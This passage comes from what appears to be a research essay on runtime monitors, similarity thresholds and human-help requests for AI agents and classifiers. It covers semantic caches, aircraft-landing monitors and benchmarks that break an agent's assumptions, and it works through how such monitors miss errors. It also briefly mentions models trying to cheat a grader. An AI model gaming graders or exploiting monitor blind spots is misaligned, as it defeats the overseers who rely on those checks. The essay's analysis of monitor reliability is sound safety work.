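Using both scores worked better than using either one. With only the risk score, the robot rarely asked for help and failed in eight of 20 runs, which fits the argument that estimated risk is unreliable in unfamiliar states. However, the request counts exclude the failed runs. The difference between 18 and 20 successes could easily be chance. The 24-point advantage without help is more convincing, but it appears to come from one trained robot per version, and retraining could change the gap.

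In a separate study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. With both novelty and risk scores, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session, compared with 5.1 for the next-best method, and asked for help less often. This is good evidence that the system used people's time well, but the study did not test the two scores separately.

The novelty score reflects uncertainty, because it measures how much the policies disagree rather than how far a state is from the demonstrations. The policies may agree about a state that is far from every demonstration, just as the four models all predicted that A would succeed.

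### Setting the threshold by the cost of mistakes

Luijkx, Ajanović and colleagues (2025), in *ASKDAGGER*, use a single uncertainty score instead of separate novelty and risk scores. They also change how the system sets its threshold. ThriftyDAgger aims for a fixed rate of requests, however well the robot is doing. In the newer system, the operator chooses one of these targets:

- *sensitivity*, the share of bad plans on which the robot asks for help
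- *specificity*, the share of good plans on which it acts alone
- a minimum success rate for the robot and the person together

The choice depends on costs. If failures are expensive, the operator can require high sensitivity. If interruptions are expensive, high specificity makes more sense.

To meet the target, the system needs a record of which plans were bad, but a person judges a plan only when the robot asks. So the robot also asks on some randomly chosen steps. For the remaining steps, the system estimates the missing judgments from how often plans with similar uncertainty have failed.

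The random requests also catch some bad plans that fall below the threshold. If the threshold alone has sensitivity $\sigma$ and the robot asks at random with probability $r$, the overall sensitivity is

$$\sigma + r(1-\sigma)$$

In a simulated test of picking up and placing objects, Luijkx and colleagues aimed for 90% sensitivity with random requests on 20% of steps. The threshold had to catch only 87.5% of bad plans, because the random requests would catch a fifth of the rest ($0.875 + 0.2 \times 0.125 = 0.9$). The system stayed close to its target on every task, and also in a separate test on handwritten digits with nine targets for each of the three measures.

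In another change, the robot shows the person what it plans to do. The person can approve the plan, correct it, or save it as an example of a different task. If the robot has to pack an alarm clock but plans to pick up a toy, the plan can still teach it how to pack the toy. Luijkx and colleagues report that in the simulated tests, their system performed at least as well as ThriftyDAgger with far fewer human demonstrations.

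Choosing a sensitivity target based on the consequences of errors is an improvement, but sensitivity gives every failure equal weight. At 90% sensitivity, one bad plan in ten still goes ahead, and these are mostly plans the robot is confident about. If the operations agent used this method and was confident about A, only a random request would stop it, so with random requests on 20% of steps, A would go ahead four times out of five. Weighting each failure by its harm would give an operator a better target, but someone would have to estimate that harm.

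### Unlike the training data, or wrong?

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) draw a similar distinction for image classifiers in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They argue that a safety monitor should detect inputs the model gets wrong, which they call *out-of-model-scope*, rather than inputs that merely differ from the training data. Which inputs are out-of-model-scope depends on the model, since a better model gets fewer wrong.

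In one of their examples, a network correctly classified 93.7% of a set of ordinary pictures, but only 80.4% after the pictures were brightened by a factor of two. Suppose a monitor receives 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 brightened pictures, and rejects exactly the brightened ones. The network is wrong on 196 of the pictures the monitor rejects and 63 of those it accepts. So although the monitor detects unfamiliar pictures perfectly, it catches only 76% of the network's errors, and 80% of its rejections are unnecessary because the network classified those pictures correctly.

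Guérin and colleagues tested how often this matters. They used two networks with each of 27 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image sets, giving 54 scenarios. The unfamiliar sets contained new classes, altered pictures, or *adversarial attacks*, which are small changes designed to fool a network. Because they knew which set each picture came from, they could simulate a detector that always recognised unfamiliar pictures.

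Even this perfect detector missed errors. In tests that included new classes, the median share of errors it caught was below 93%. Every answer the network gave for a new class was necessarily wrong, and the detector caught all of those errors, but it missed some on familiar pictures. The detector did worse on altered pictures and attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

The result for new classes depends heavily on how common unfamiliar pictures are. If a network is wrong on 6.3% of 1,000 familiar pictures and on all 1,000 new ones, a perfect novelty detector catches 94% of the errors. With only 10 new pictures, it catches 10 of 73 errors, or 14%. An agent that mostly does routine work is closer to the second case, so most of its failures may be on familiar actions. Catching failures on new actions may still be worthwhile if they are much more harmful.

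Guérin and colleagues also compared six monitors and found that the best at detecting unfamiliar pictures was not necessarily the best at detecting errors. In another experiment, they set up a monitor without the training pictures that the network had misclassified. The average share of errors the monitor caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. The gain is small, but it supports measuring novelty from successes alone.

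### Monitors for landing an aircraft

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) applied this distinction to a network that locates the runway in images from an approaching aircraft. They used three monitors. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range the system was designed for. The second compares simple properties of the image, such as brightness, with those of the training images. The third, for model scope, compares the network's internal values with those it produced when its output was correct.

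The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. The percentages in the table follow from the published results.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Rejected images with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design conditions | 20.5% | 23% | 22% |
| Training images | 19.1% | 20% | 21% |
| Model scope | 10.6% | 20% | 38% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 24% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected 31% of all images unnecessarily. This is only slightly better than chance, since rejecting 40.8% of the images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The monitors for design conditions and training images did barely better than random rejection, while the model-scope monitor caught nearly twice as many errors as it would have by chance. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, but accept that they reject too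 many good images for safety-critical use.

The results were very different on degraded images. With heavy noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The monitor for training images rejected all of them, while the model-scope monitor caught only about 6% of the errors. In moderate fog, the network was wrong on only 26% of images. The monitor for training images caught about three-quarters of those errors, but it unnecessarily rejected 59% of all images.

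Dario and colleagues explain that the model-scope monitor depends on the network's internal values, so whatever disrupts the network can also disrupt the monitor. They recommend filtering out clearly unfamiliar images first and using the monitor on the rest. ThriftyDAgger ignores estimated risk in novel states for much the same reason.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) define "out-of-model-scope" differently. An image is outside the model's scope if the network's internal activity lacks the features needed for the task, whether or not the network's answer is correct. They broke that activity into 512 features and compared how often each was active in images from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite imagery. They classed features with similar rates across all four sources as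 *content*, such as runway edges and markings, and the rest as *style*, such as textures and colours typical of one source.

A simple classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 using only 34 of the features, 78% of which were content features. Its task was to separate images that showed the runway from images cropped to exclude all four of the runway's corners. The result shows that the classifier can detect when the runway is missing, but not that it can detect when the network has misjudged the position of a visible runway.

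The second kind of error matters because, as Valentin and colleagues note, an error of more than two pixels can put the aircraft's estimated position off by hundreds of metres. Their network's median error was 1.9 pixels, so the error may exceed two pixels on nearly half of the test images. Those images would be a much better test of whether the monitor can detect a dangerous answer.

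## How surface similarity produces false familiarity

A similarity score usually averages over many features of an action, while the outcome may depend on only one of them. Suppose the operations agent's log records 20 features of each deletion, such as the command, the user account, the folder's age and the server. A new deletion that matches an old one on 19 of the 20 is 95% similar to it. If only the server differs, as in deletion A, the new deletion destroys live data, even though the old one removed an expired folder.

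Let $m_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ matches and 0 if it doesn't, and let the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The similarity is

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i m_i$$

If all $n$ features have equal weight, a single mismatch leaves a similarity score of $s = 1 - 1/n$, which is 95% with 20 features and 99% with 100. A more detailed description can therefore make a critical mismatch harder to see.

Giving important features more weight helps, but only a few can have enough weight to trigger a flag on their own. If the operator flags actions with a similarity below 0.9, a single mismatch triggers a flag only when that feature's weight is above 0.1. Because the weights sum to 1, at most nine features can meet that condition, and a deletion can easily go wrong in more than nine ways. The operator can avoid this limit by flagging any mismatch on a list of critical features, however familiar the rest of the action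 looks, but this requires someone to know which features are critical.

The earlier tests with negated sentences and changed numbers showed that an embedding has an effect similar to averaging a list of features, though it doesn't literally do so.

### Why errors gather at high scores

An agent tends to propose actions that resemble its successes, partly because it copies similar memories, as Xiong and colleagues found. Most of its proposals, including most of its mistakes, therefore get high similarity scores.

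Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 actions, and 950 of them have a similarity score above 0.9. If 1% of those would fail, and 10% of the other 50 would, we expect 9.5 failures in the first group and 5 in the second. The score is informative, since a low-scoring action is ten times as likely to fail, but about two-thirds of the failures come from the group that looks safe.

Supervision makes the pattern stronger. If a person checks every low-scoring action and catches all five failures among them, every failure that reaches the servers has a high score. An operator who studied only those incidents might conclude that the score is worthless, even though the reviewer used it to catch a third of all failures.

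### People and surface similarity

People make similar mistakes. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Chi, Feltovich and Glaser asked eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had recently taken a mechanics course to sort 24 textbook mechanics problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates tended to put inclined-plane problems in one pile and spring problems in another. The PhD students sorted by the principle that solves the problem, such as conservation of energy, so a spring problem and an inclined-plane problem could end up together.

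The contrast is probably less sharp than that small study suggests. *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task* (Mason and Singh, 2011) gave a similar task to three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each and found a large overlap between the better introductory students and physics graduate students.

Other experiments tested whether people notice that an old case is useful. In Gick and Holyoak's experiments (1980, 1983), participants had to destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also damage healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of people found it unaided. Some participants first read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army into groups and sending them along different roads. About 30% of them found the solution, rising to about 75% when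 the experimenters hinted that the story might help. Most people could use the analogy, but many didn't think of it because a fortress doesn't look like a tumour. Missing the analogy is closer to false novelty, as with deletion B.

Brian Ross's experiments produced the opposite error. In *Remindings and Their Effects in Learning a Cognitive Skill* (1984), he taught people principles of probability, each with a worked example set in a particular story. When a test problem shared its story with the example for a different principle, people did worse than on a problem with an unrelated story. The familiar story apparently reminded them of the wrong example. In *This Is Like That* (1987), he also changed the roles that people and objects played in the problem. Participants then tended to put numbers into the formula the wrong way round, even when they could see the formula. An agent that has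 often copied the production database over the test database would make much the same mistake if it then copied test over production.

People don't always rely so heavily on surface similarity. In *How Analogies Are Generated* (2000), Blanchette and Dunbar asked participants to invent analogies for a political argument about government deficits. Most of the analogies came from unrelated subjects and shared the argument's structure. But inventing an analogy is a different task from recalling a particular example, and an agent that searches its log for the nearest embedding is doing something closer to recall.

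### Reusing old answers

*Semantic caches* provide much larger tests of the same problem. A semantic cache stores users' questions to a language model along with the model's answers. When a new question arrives, the cache finds the stored question with the most similar embedding. If the similarity is above a threshold, the user gets the old answer, which avoids running the model. Otherwise the model answers, and the cache stores the new pair.

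The savings can be large because people repeat themselves. In *MeanCache*, Gill, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 27,000 questions that 20 people had sent to ChatGPT. On average, 31% of a person's questions were highly similar to one they had already asked.

A cache shows false familiarity when it reuses a wrong answer, and false novelty when it runs the model even though the stored answer would have been good enough. Researchers can check these decisions by running the model anyway and comparing its answer with the stored one. They cannot check a deletion this way because it would destroy data, so caches provide far more evidence about similarity thresholds than agent logs do.

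*Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) reports the caching result closest to deletion A. It tested caches on 10,000 artificial shopping requests that followed a common pattern but asked for different items. Every answer reused by GPTCache, a widely used cache with a fixed similarity threshold, was wrong. The requests were similar enough to pass the threshold, but each old answer was for another item. A cache designed to adapt the old answer to the new item served more than 97% of the requests, and about 2% of its reused answers were wrong. Its error rate rose when the verbs in the requests also varied.

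Sometimes the important difference lies outside the text the cache compares. "Delete the oldest one" could refer to a log file in one conversation and a customer database in another. Gill and colleagues therefore store the earlier questions in a conversation and reuse an answer only if that context matches too. On questions that depended on context, their cache's precision was 32% higher than GPTCache's. For an agent, the equivalent would be to compare the server's state as well as the instruction.

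A request can also match two stored requests that don't match each other, as *From Exact Hits to Close Enough* (Biton and Friedman, 2026) points out. Suppose three embeddings lie in one plane, each 25° from the next. The middle one has a cosine similarity of 0.91 with each of its neighbours, but the outer two have a similarity of only 0.64. With a threshold of 0.88, one of the paper's settings, the middle request matches both of the others, but they don't match each other. This makes the gradual drift described earlier easy to miss, because four such steps in the same direction would each pass the threshold but lead to a request 100° from the first, with a similarity below zero.

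### Why no single threshold works

In the running example, no threshold on wording could flag A and pass B, because the score ranked them in the wrong order. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about caches. If a question that a stored answer doesn't fit scores at least as high on similarity as one it does fit, every threshold that accepts the right match also accepts the wrong one.

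Even identical questions can be a bad match. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the stored question and the new one both ask for the tallest mountain in the Alps, but the stored answer is the Matterhorn instead of Mont Blanc. The similarity score compares the questions, but the match is valid only if the stored answer fits the new question.

*vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025) compared the similarity scores of correct and incorrect matches on 45,000 classification questions, such as which department of a shop a product belongs to. The average similarity was 0.84 for one group and 0.85 for the other, so the score hardly distinguished them. This sample probably exaggerates the overlap, because it includes only questions that the cache sent to the model, which it tends to do when it isn't confident about a match. On a set of chatbot questions, the chance of a correct match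 rose with similarity, from low to nearly 100%.

The best threshold, estimated separately for each stored classification question, ranged from 0.71 to 1.0. Using 0.71 for every question would accept many wrong answers, while using 1.0 would reject nearly every paraphrase.

Raising the threshold can do little to reduce wrong matches. The table shows results on the chatbot questions for three fixed thresholds and for vCache, the system Schroeder and colleagues built. The last column is calculated from the other two.

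| Rule | Questions answered from the cache | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Wrong answers, as a share of reused answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of at least 0.97 | 67% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| Similarity of at least 0.98 | 53% | 4.1% | 7.7% |
| Similarity of at least 0.99 | 37% | 2.5% | 6.8% |
| vCache, 2% error limit | 41% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| vCache, 5% error limit | 54% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

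Raising the threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 halved the number of wrong answers, mostly because the cache reused far fewer answers overall. The share of reused answers that were wrong fell by only one percentage point. An operator who raised an agent's threshold in the same way would get many more approval requests, and the actions that still passed would be only slightly safer.

Errors can also accumulate as the record grows. On 150,000 search queries, a similarity threshold of 0.99 had given wrong answers to 1.7% of queries by the end. Schroeder and colleagues report that the error rate of fixed thresholds was still rising. With more stored questions, a new question is more likely to have a very close neighbour, whose answer may still be wrong for the new question. An agent's growing log could make its actions look more familiar for the same reason.

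A similarity score such as 0.99 isn't comparable between embedding models. According to *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026), random pairs of questions had an average similarity of about 0 under one model and between 0.69 and 0.76 under another. A threshold of 0.55 was reasonable for the first model, but under the second it would have matched practically every pair. If an operator upgrades the embedding model and keeps the old threshold, almost any action could count as familiar.

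### A separate threshold for each stored answer

vCache learns how similar a question must be to each stored question before it can safely reuse the answer. Whenever it runs the model instead, it records the similarity $s$ and whether the stored answer would have been right. It then fits an S-shaped curve to these observations:

$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma(s-t)}}$$

Here $p(s)$ is the chance that the stored answer is right, $t$ is the similarity at which that chance is 50%, and $\gamma$ sets how steeply the curve rises. Each stored question has its own $t$ and $\gamma$.

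The user chooses a maximum error rate $\delta$. If the cache runs the model with probability $\tau$ and reuses the answer otherwise, the chance of serving a wrong answer is $(1-\tau)(1-p)$. To keep this below $\delta$, the cache needs

$$\tau \ge 1 - \frac{\delta}{1-p}$$

If the error limit is 1% and a stored answer is 95% likely to be right, the cache must run the model at least 80% of the time. It can always reuse an answer that is 99% likely to be right. The estimate of this probability, $p$, may rest on few observations, so vCache replaces it with a pessimistic value.

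This appears to work much better than a fixed threshold. In the table above, vCache at the 2% limit reused slightly more answers than the 0.99 threshold did, with a fifth as many errors. But the guarantee assumes that the questions are independent and keep coming from the same source, and that the S-shaped curve is correct.

The method also needs examples of wrong matches before it can learn where they occur. If an old test-server deletion had its own curve, that curve would be fitted to later test-server deletions, nearly all of which succeeded. In the running example, deletion A has a cosine similarity of 0.995 to its nearest neighbour, so the curve would give it a high chance of success. A cache can learn about a wrong match by running the model once more, but if the operations agent had to learn by running A, it would delete the live data to get its first example.

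### Do the guarantees hold?

In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) tested vCache and several other caching methods on five streams of questions with error limits of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, making 15 combinations of stream and limit. Fixed similarity thresholds of 0.97 and 0.98 exceeded the limit in six combinations, and 0.99 exceeded it in five. In its worst case, the 0.99 threshold gave wrong answers to about 2.6% of questions, more than five times the strictest limit. vCache exceeded the limit in one combination, by 43%.

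The largest failure came from setting a threshold on early data and never updating it. One method chose a safe threshold from the first 10% of each stream. In one stream, the questions were sorted by their correct category, so the later questions were unlike the early ones. The method's error rate on that stream was between 11% and 13%, against a limit of 1%. An operator who sets a threshold during months of test-server work and keeps it when the agent moves to production takes the same risk.

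vCache's caution has a cost too. On the three streams in random order, its error rate was only 12% to 55% of what the limit allowed, so it could have reused more answers. It never reuses an answer until it has four observations for that stored question, and 33% to 64% of its decisions involved one with fewer.

Cui and colleagues built a cache called Surplus that pools observations from paraphrases of the same question. It stayed within the limit in all 15 combinations and reused 40% more answers than vCache on the randomly ordered streams. Pooling is safe only if the questions in a group are equivalent. Surplus adds a question to a group when a model's answer confirms the match, which is a better basis than similarity alone. An operator would have no equally easy way to confirm that two server actions are equivalent.

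Surplus also audits itself by running the model on a random sample of the questions it would otherwise have answered from the cache. If the probability of an audit is $\phi$, and the audits find $A$ wrong answers, the estimated number of wrong answers that users received is

$$\frac{1-\phi}{\phi}\,A$$

Suppose the operator of an agent has a person check a random 5% of the actions that the similarity score would let through, and the person finds three that should not run. Since 19 actions go unchecked for each one checked, the operator can estimate that $19 \times 3 = 57$ other bad actions did run. This estimate is right on average, even if the work changes over time, as long as the audits are random. With just three cases it is very rough, and its standard deviation is about 34. It can still show that the score is much less reliable than it looked, but each bad action the score lets through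 has only a 5% chance of being stopped.

All these error rates depend on what counts as a correct answer. For search queries, Cui and colleagues found that human reviewers applied a stricter standard than the test labels. vCache limits how often a reused answer differs from the model's own, so it offers no protection when the model is wrong. *Many Steps into One* (2026) reimplemented vCache for agents that reuse earlier work and checked the reused answers against known correct ones. Between 62% and 92% were wrong. Most of these errors came from the model, which got only 8% to 38% of the tasks right without the cache. An action that looks familiar because it resembles a logged one is therefore no more reliable than the judgement that put the earlier action in the log.

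Better similarity scores help somewhat. *MVR-cache* (2026) splits each question into segments and compares several embeddings instead of one, which could keep a small but important phrase from being averaged out. It reports more reuse than vCache within the same error limits. Cui and colleagues had a competing system, but they ran MVR-cache from its own code. In one of their tests the gain was small, with the share of search queries answered from the cache rising from 3.01% to 3.17% at a 1% error limit.

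A partial mismatch isn't always harmful. *KGCache* (2026) reuses the facts that a system looked up for an earlier question. On one of its two sets of questions, matched questions needed partly different facts at every similarity threshold that produced any matches. With the threshold at 0.95 for that set and 0.90 for the other, final answer quality stayed within 1.2 percentage points of that of a system without a cache. The model could presumably answer many questions despite a few missing facts, whereas a command on a server has no later step that could make up for a mismatch.

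### Small edits that change the method

A small edit to a mathematics problem can make the old solution useless. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used such edits to test whether language models detect the difference. Twelve PhD students edited 279 difficult problems from school competitions in two ways, changing as little text as possible each time. A *simple* edit changed the answer but not the method, while a *hard* edit made the original method fail.

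One of the original problems has ten people around a table. Three are chosen at random to give a presentation, and the question is how likely they are to be in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the second presenter must be sitting next to both the first and the third. The second presenter must therefore be in the middle, which is true in a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this wrong in 10 of 20 attempts. In 3 of those 10, it treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

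The table gives the percentage of problems that four of the 18 models solved.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

Every model scored 5 to 32 percentage points lower on the hard edits than on the originals. These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are far better at mathematics, so the scores are a poor guide to how often a new agent would make this mistake.

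The drop also has more than one cause. The hard versions often require more advanced mathematics, so a model could recognise that the old method fails and still not find a new one. To separate the causes, Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors by hand. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to *memorisation*, in which the model applied a familiar method, or assumed the familiar conditions, without checking that they still held. The models rarely copied an old solution word for word. Twenty errors is a small sample, and the inspectors had to guess at the model's reasons from its written solution.

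The researchers also tested whether an embedding search could find the original problem from its edited version. They ranked all 279 originals by similarity and took the *mean reciprocal rank*, which averages 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. It was 0.995 for simple edits and 0.986 for hard ones, so the original came first for at least 97% of the problems even after hard edits. An agent that searches its memory by similarity would therefore almost always retrieve the old solution, whether or not the method still worked and however good the agent was at mathematics.

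Showing models the original problem and its solution helped nearly all of them on the simple edits. On the hard edits, it corrected 24% to 40% of the large commercial models' errors, probably because parts of the old solution were still useful, but it also made them fail many problems they had previously solved. The two effects nearly cancelled, and most models improved by less than five percentage points. Retrieving a past success can therefore be worthwhile even when the new case differs, but an operator shouldn't take the retrieval as evidence that the old method applies.

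### Ariane 501

Engineers can make the same mistake without any similarity score. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the accident to a navigation unit whose software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

One part of that software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold values above 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number always stayed within this range. Ariane 5 followed a different trajectory, on which it gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast. The number became too large, the conversion failed, and the unit shut down.

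A backup unit running the same software had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces began to tear it apart, which triggered its self-destruct system. Two identical units protect against a random fault in one of them but not against an assumption they share, and the four models that agreed about deletion A had the same weakness.

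The calculation that failed was part of a procedure for aligning the unit before lift-off. The procedure kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight because of a requirement carried over from Ariane 4. Ariane 5 had no use for it after lift-off, but the engineers left it in, apparently because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well.

The engineers had already identified seven variables that could cause an error if their values grew too large, and had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That reasoning was correct for the horizontal velocity on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5.

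A comparison of the two navigation units would have found almost no difference, because the change was in the rocket's trajectory. The unit's specification didn't include Ariane 5's trajectory, and nobody tested the unit under those flight conditions before the launch. The board said a ground test with simulated signals for the new trajectory would have exposed the fault.

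## Comparing actions by what past success depended on

The main remedy for false familiarity is for an operator to ask what an agent's earlier successes depended on and whether those conditions still hold. Ariane 5's navigation software, for example, needed the rocket's horizontal velocity to stay below a limit. An engineer who listed the software's conditions could have checked that limit against the planned trajectory.

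### Matching objects by their roles

*Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) sets out a theory of how people interpret analogies. Someone who compares a battery to a reservoir means that both store energy and release it to provide power, and it doesn't matter whether both are cylindrical. Similarly, "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400" is as good an analogy as "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

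The theory distinguishes *attributes*, which describe one object, from *relations*, which connect two or more. YELLOW(sun) is an attribute and REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun) is a relation. A *higher-order relation* connects other relations, as when the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve around it. To interpret an analogy, we pair up the objects and then follow three rules:

1. Discard the attributes.
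2. Try to keep the relations.
3. Prefer relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones. Gentner calls this the *systematicity principle*.

When an atom is compared to the solar system, the nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electrons to the planets. "Yellow" doesn't carry over from the sun to the nucleus because it is an attribute, not a relation. "More massive than" does carry over because it is part of a system of relations that includes force and motion. If the planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around it. "Hotter than" is also a relation between the sun and a planet, but it doesn't carry over because it isn't part of that system.

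Gentner calls a comparison a literal similarity if the two things share both attributes and relations, an analogy if they share only relations, and a *mere appearance match* if they share only attributes.

For the old test-server deletions, the important system is the one that explains why no live data was lost:

$$\text{CAUSE}\big(\text{SEPARATE-FROM}(\text{folder}, \text{live data}),\ \text{SURVIVES}(\text{live data}, \text{deletion})\big)$$

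Deletion B keeps this whole system. Its script plays the same role as the usual command, and being a script is only an attribute. In deletion A, the folder is linked to the live data, so the cause of the data's survival in the old deletions is missing, and we have no reason to expect the data to survive this time. Deletion A shares almost all its attributes with the old deletions but lacks the system that made them safe, so it is close to a mere appearance match.

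The theory gets both deletions right here because the description includes the link. Without the link, nothing in A would conflict with the old deletions, and we would wrongly infer from them that the live data survives. The first rule could add to the problem by discarding the label "production" as an attribute of the server. It would also discard the link if the log recorded it as a yes-or-no field, LINKED(folder), instead of a relation between the folder and the data. Gentner acknowledges that the same fact can logically take either form, and chooses the form that fits how people think about the subject. An operator should choose based on how deletions go wrong, which here means recording the link as a relation.

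Carrying a relation over can also produce a false conclusion. The theory explains what people take an analogy to mean, so somebody still has to check whether the conclusion is true of this server.

### The case that is easiest to adapt

In *case-based reasoning*, a program solves a new problem by finding an old one and adapting its solution. The review *Retrieval, reuse, revision, and retention in case-based reasoning* describes a common assumption that the less similar two problems are, the more work the adaptation takes. Smyth and Keane (1998) questioned this assumption in *Adaptation-Guided Retrieval*. Their method looks for the old case that is easiest to adapt, which may not be the most similar one.

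The earlier report *Experiments on Adaptation-Guided Retrieval in Case-Based Design* describes how the method works in Déjà Vu, a program that writes control software for vehicles that carry coils of steel around a mill. The program has two kinds of knowledge about adaptation. *Specialists* each make one local change, such as turning a one-speed movement into a two-speed movement. *Strategies* repair the side effects of those changes. For example, a faster vehicle uses more power and may run out of fuel, so one strategy adds a stop to refuel.

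Déjà Vu uses this knowledge during the search. It first drops every old case that shares no specialists with the new problem. It then drops any case with a relevant difference that no specialist can handle, and estimates how much work the remaining differences would take. Finally, it adds the work of repairing side effects and picks the case with the lowest total.

Smyth and Keane compared this with a standard similarity score on 45 problems. With 45 stored cases from one plant layout, their method found the most adaptable case every time, while the similarity score found it 70% of the time. With 120 cases from eight layouts, their method still found it every time, but the similarity score did so only 12% of the time. The score ranked cases from the same plant as the problem higher because they mentioned the same vehicles and locations, even when a case from another plant was easier to adapt.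 In a test of the whole program, the mean time to solve a problem was 2.07 seconds with their method and 6.22 seconds with the similarity score.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, since the method searches for exactly the property the test measured. The poor results for similarity are more informative, because they show how badly a search can go wrong by matching shared names when the record covers several locations, as an agent's log does when the agent works on several servers.

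An easy adaptation isn't necessarily safe either. Turning an old deletion into A takes one changed argument, so a program that counted only edits would rate A as very easy. Déjà Vu would do better if it had a rule that changing the server may change what the folder is linked to, like its rule that changing the speed affects the fuel. Another feature worth copying is that Déjà Vu rejects an old case if no specialist covers a difference, whereas a similarity score would only fall slightly.

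Most agent memory systems still retrieve memories by similarity, which the survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) calls the dominant approach. *Jetriever* (2026) accepts that similarity is hard to beat when the useful memory shares words with the question. Similarity fails when the two have little wording in common. For example, an agent may recall a user's nut allergy when asked about it, but suggest a recipe without using that memory. *UpliftMem* (2026) instead values a set of memories by how much it improves the agent's performance. That is closer to Smyth and Keane's idea, but a memory that usually helps can still be wrong for the present case. According to *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026), existing systems generally pass an old experience to the agent without checking whether its assumptions about the environment still hold.

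### Breaking one assumption at a time

Singh and colleagues built AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection) to find out what happens to an agent when one of those assumptions fails. It starts with a task that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as counting the error messages in a set of log files. GPT-5.5 attempts the task eight times, and AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds. The model then reads the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them, with evidence for each. They fall into four types:

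- **Perception:** what the agent expects to find, such as a file in a certain place.
- **Control:** which tools and commands it can use.
- **Constraints:** what it has permission and resources to do.
- **Dynamics:** how the system responds to a command.

GPT-5.5 next alters the environment so that one assumption no longer holds. The instruction and the grading program stay the same. AGNI keeps the altered task only if the old reference solution now fails, a revised solution passes, and GPT-5.5 solves it at least once in eight new attempts. It also rejects tasks in which a run succeeded without adapting or the model tried to cheat the grader.

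This produced 345 test pairs of original and altered tasks from three collections. Seven models attempted each task five times without being told of the change. Average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on Endless Terminals, from 56.2% to 39.8% on Terminal-Bench 2, and from 63.6% to 37.6% on TB-Lite. The table shows the results for Endless Terminals. The last column gives the share of runs on altered tasks in which the model repeated a failed approach at least once.

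| Model | Original tasks solved | Altered tasks solved | Runs repeating a failed approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 15.2% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 27.8% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 40.7% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 28.1% |

The models that did best on the original tasks generally did best on the altered ones too, but there were clear exceptions. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 by about two points on the original tasks but trailed it by 13 on the altered ones. An operator choosing between them by past success rate would pick GPT-5.4-mini, even though it does worse when an assumption is broken.

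The assumptions came from GPT-5.5's runs, but they apparently mattered to the other models too, since every model used the altered part of the system in at least 90% of its runs. The task selection may still favour GPT-5.5, because AGNI kept only tasks that that model had solved in both versions.

### Noticing a change and acting on it

In another test on Endless Terminals, Singh and colleagues told the agents exactly what had changed but not what to do about it. This recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover and diagnose the change during the task. This is the study's best evidence for checking assumptions beforehand, although a real check would first have to find the broken assumption, which the researchers supplied here.

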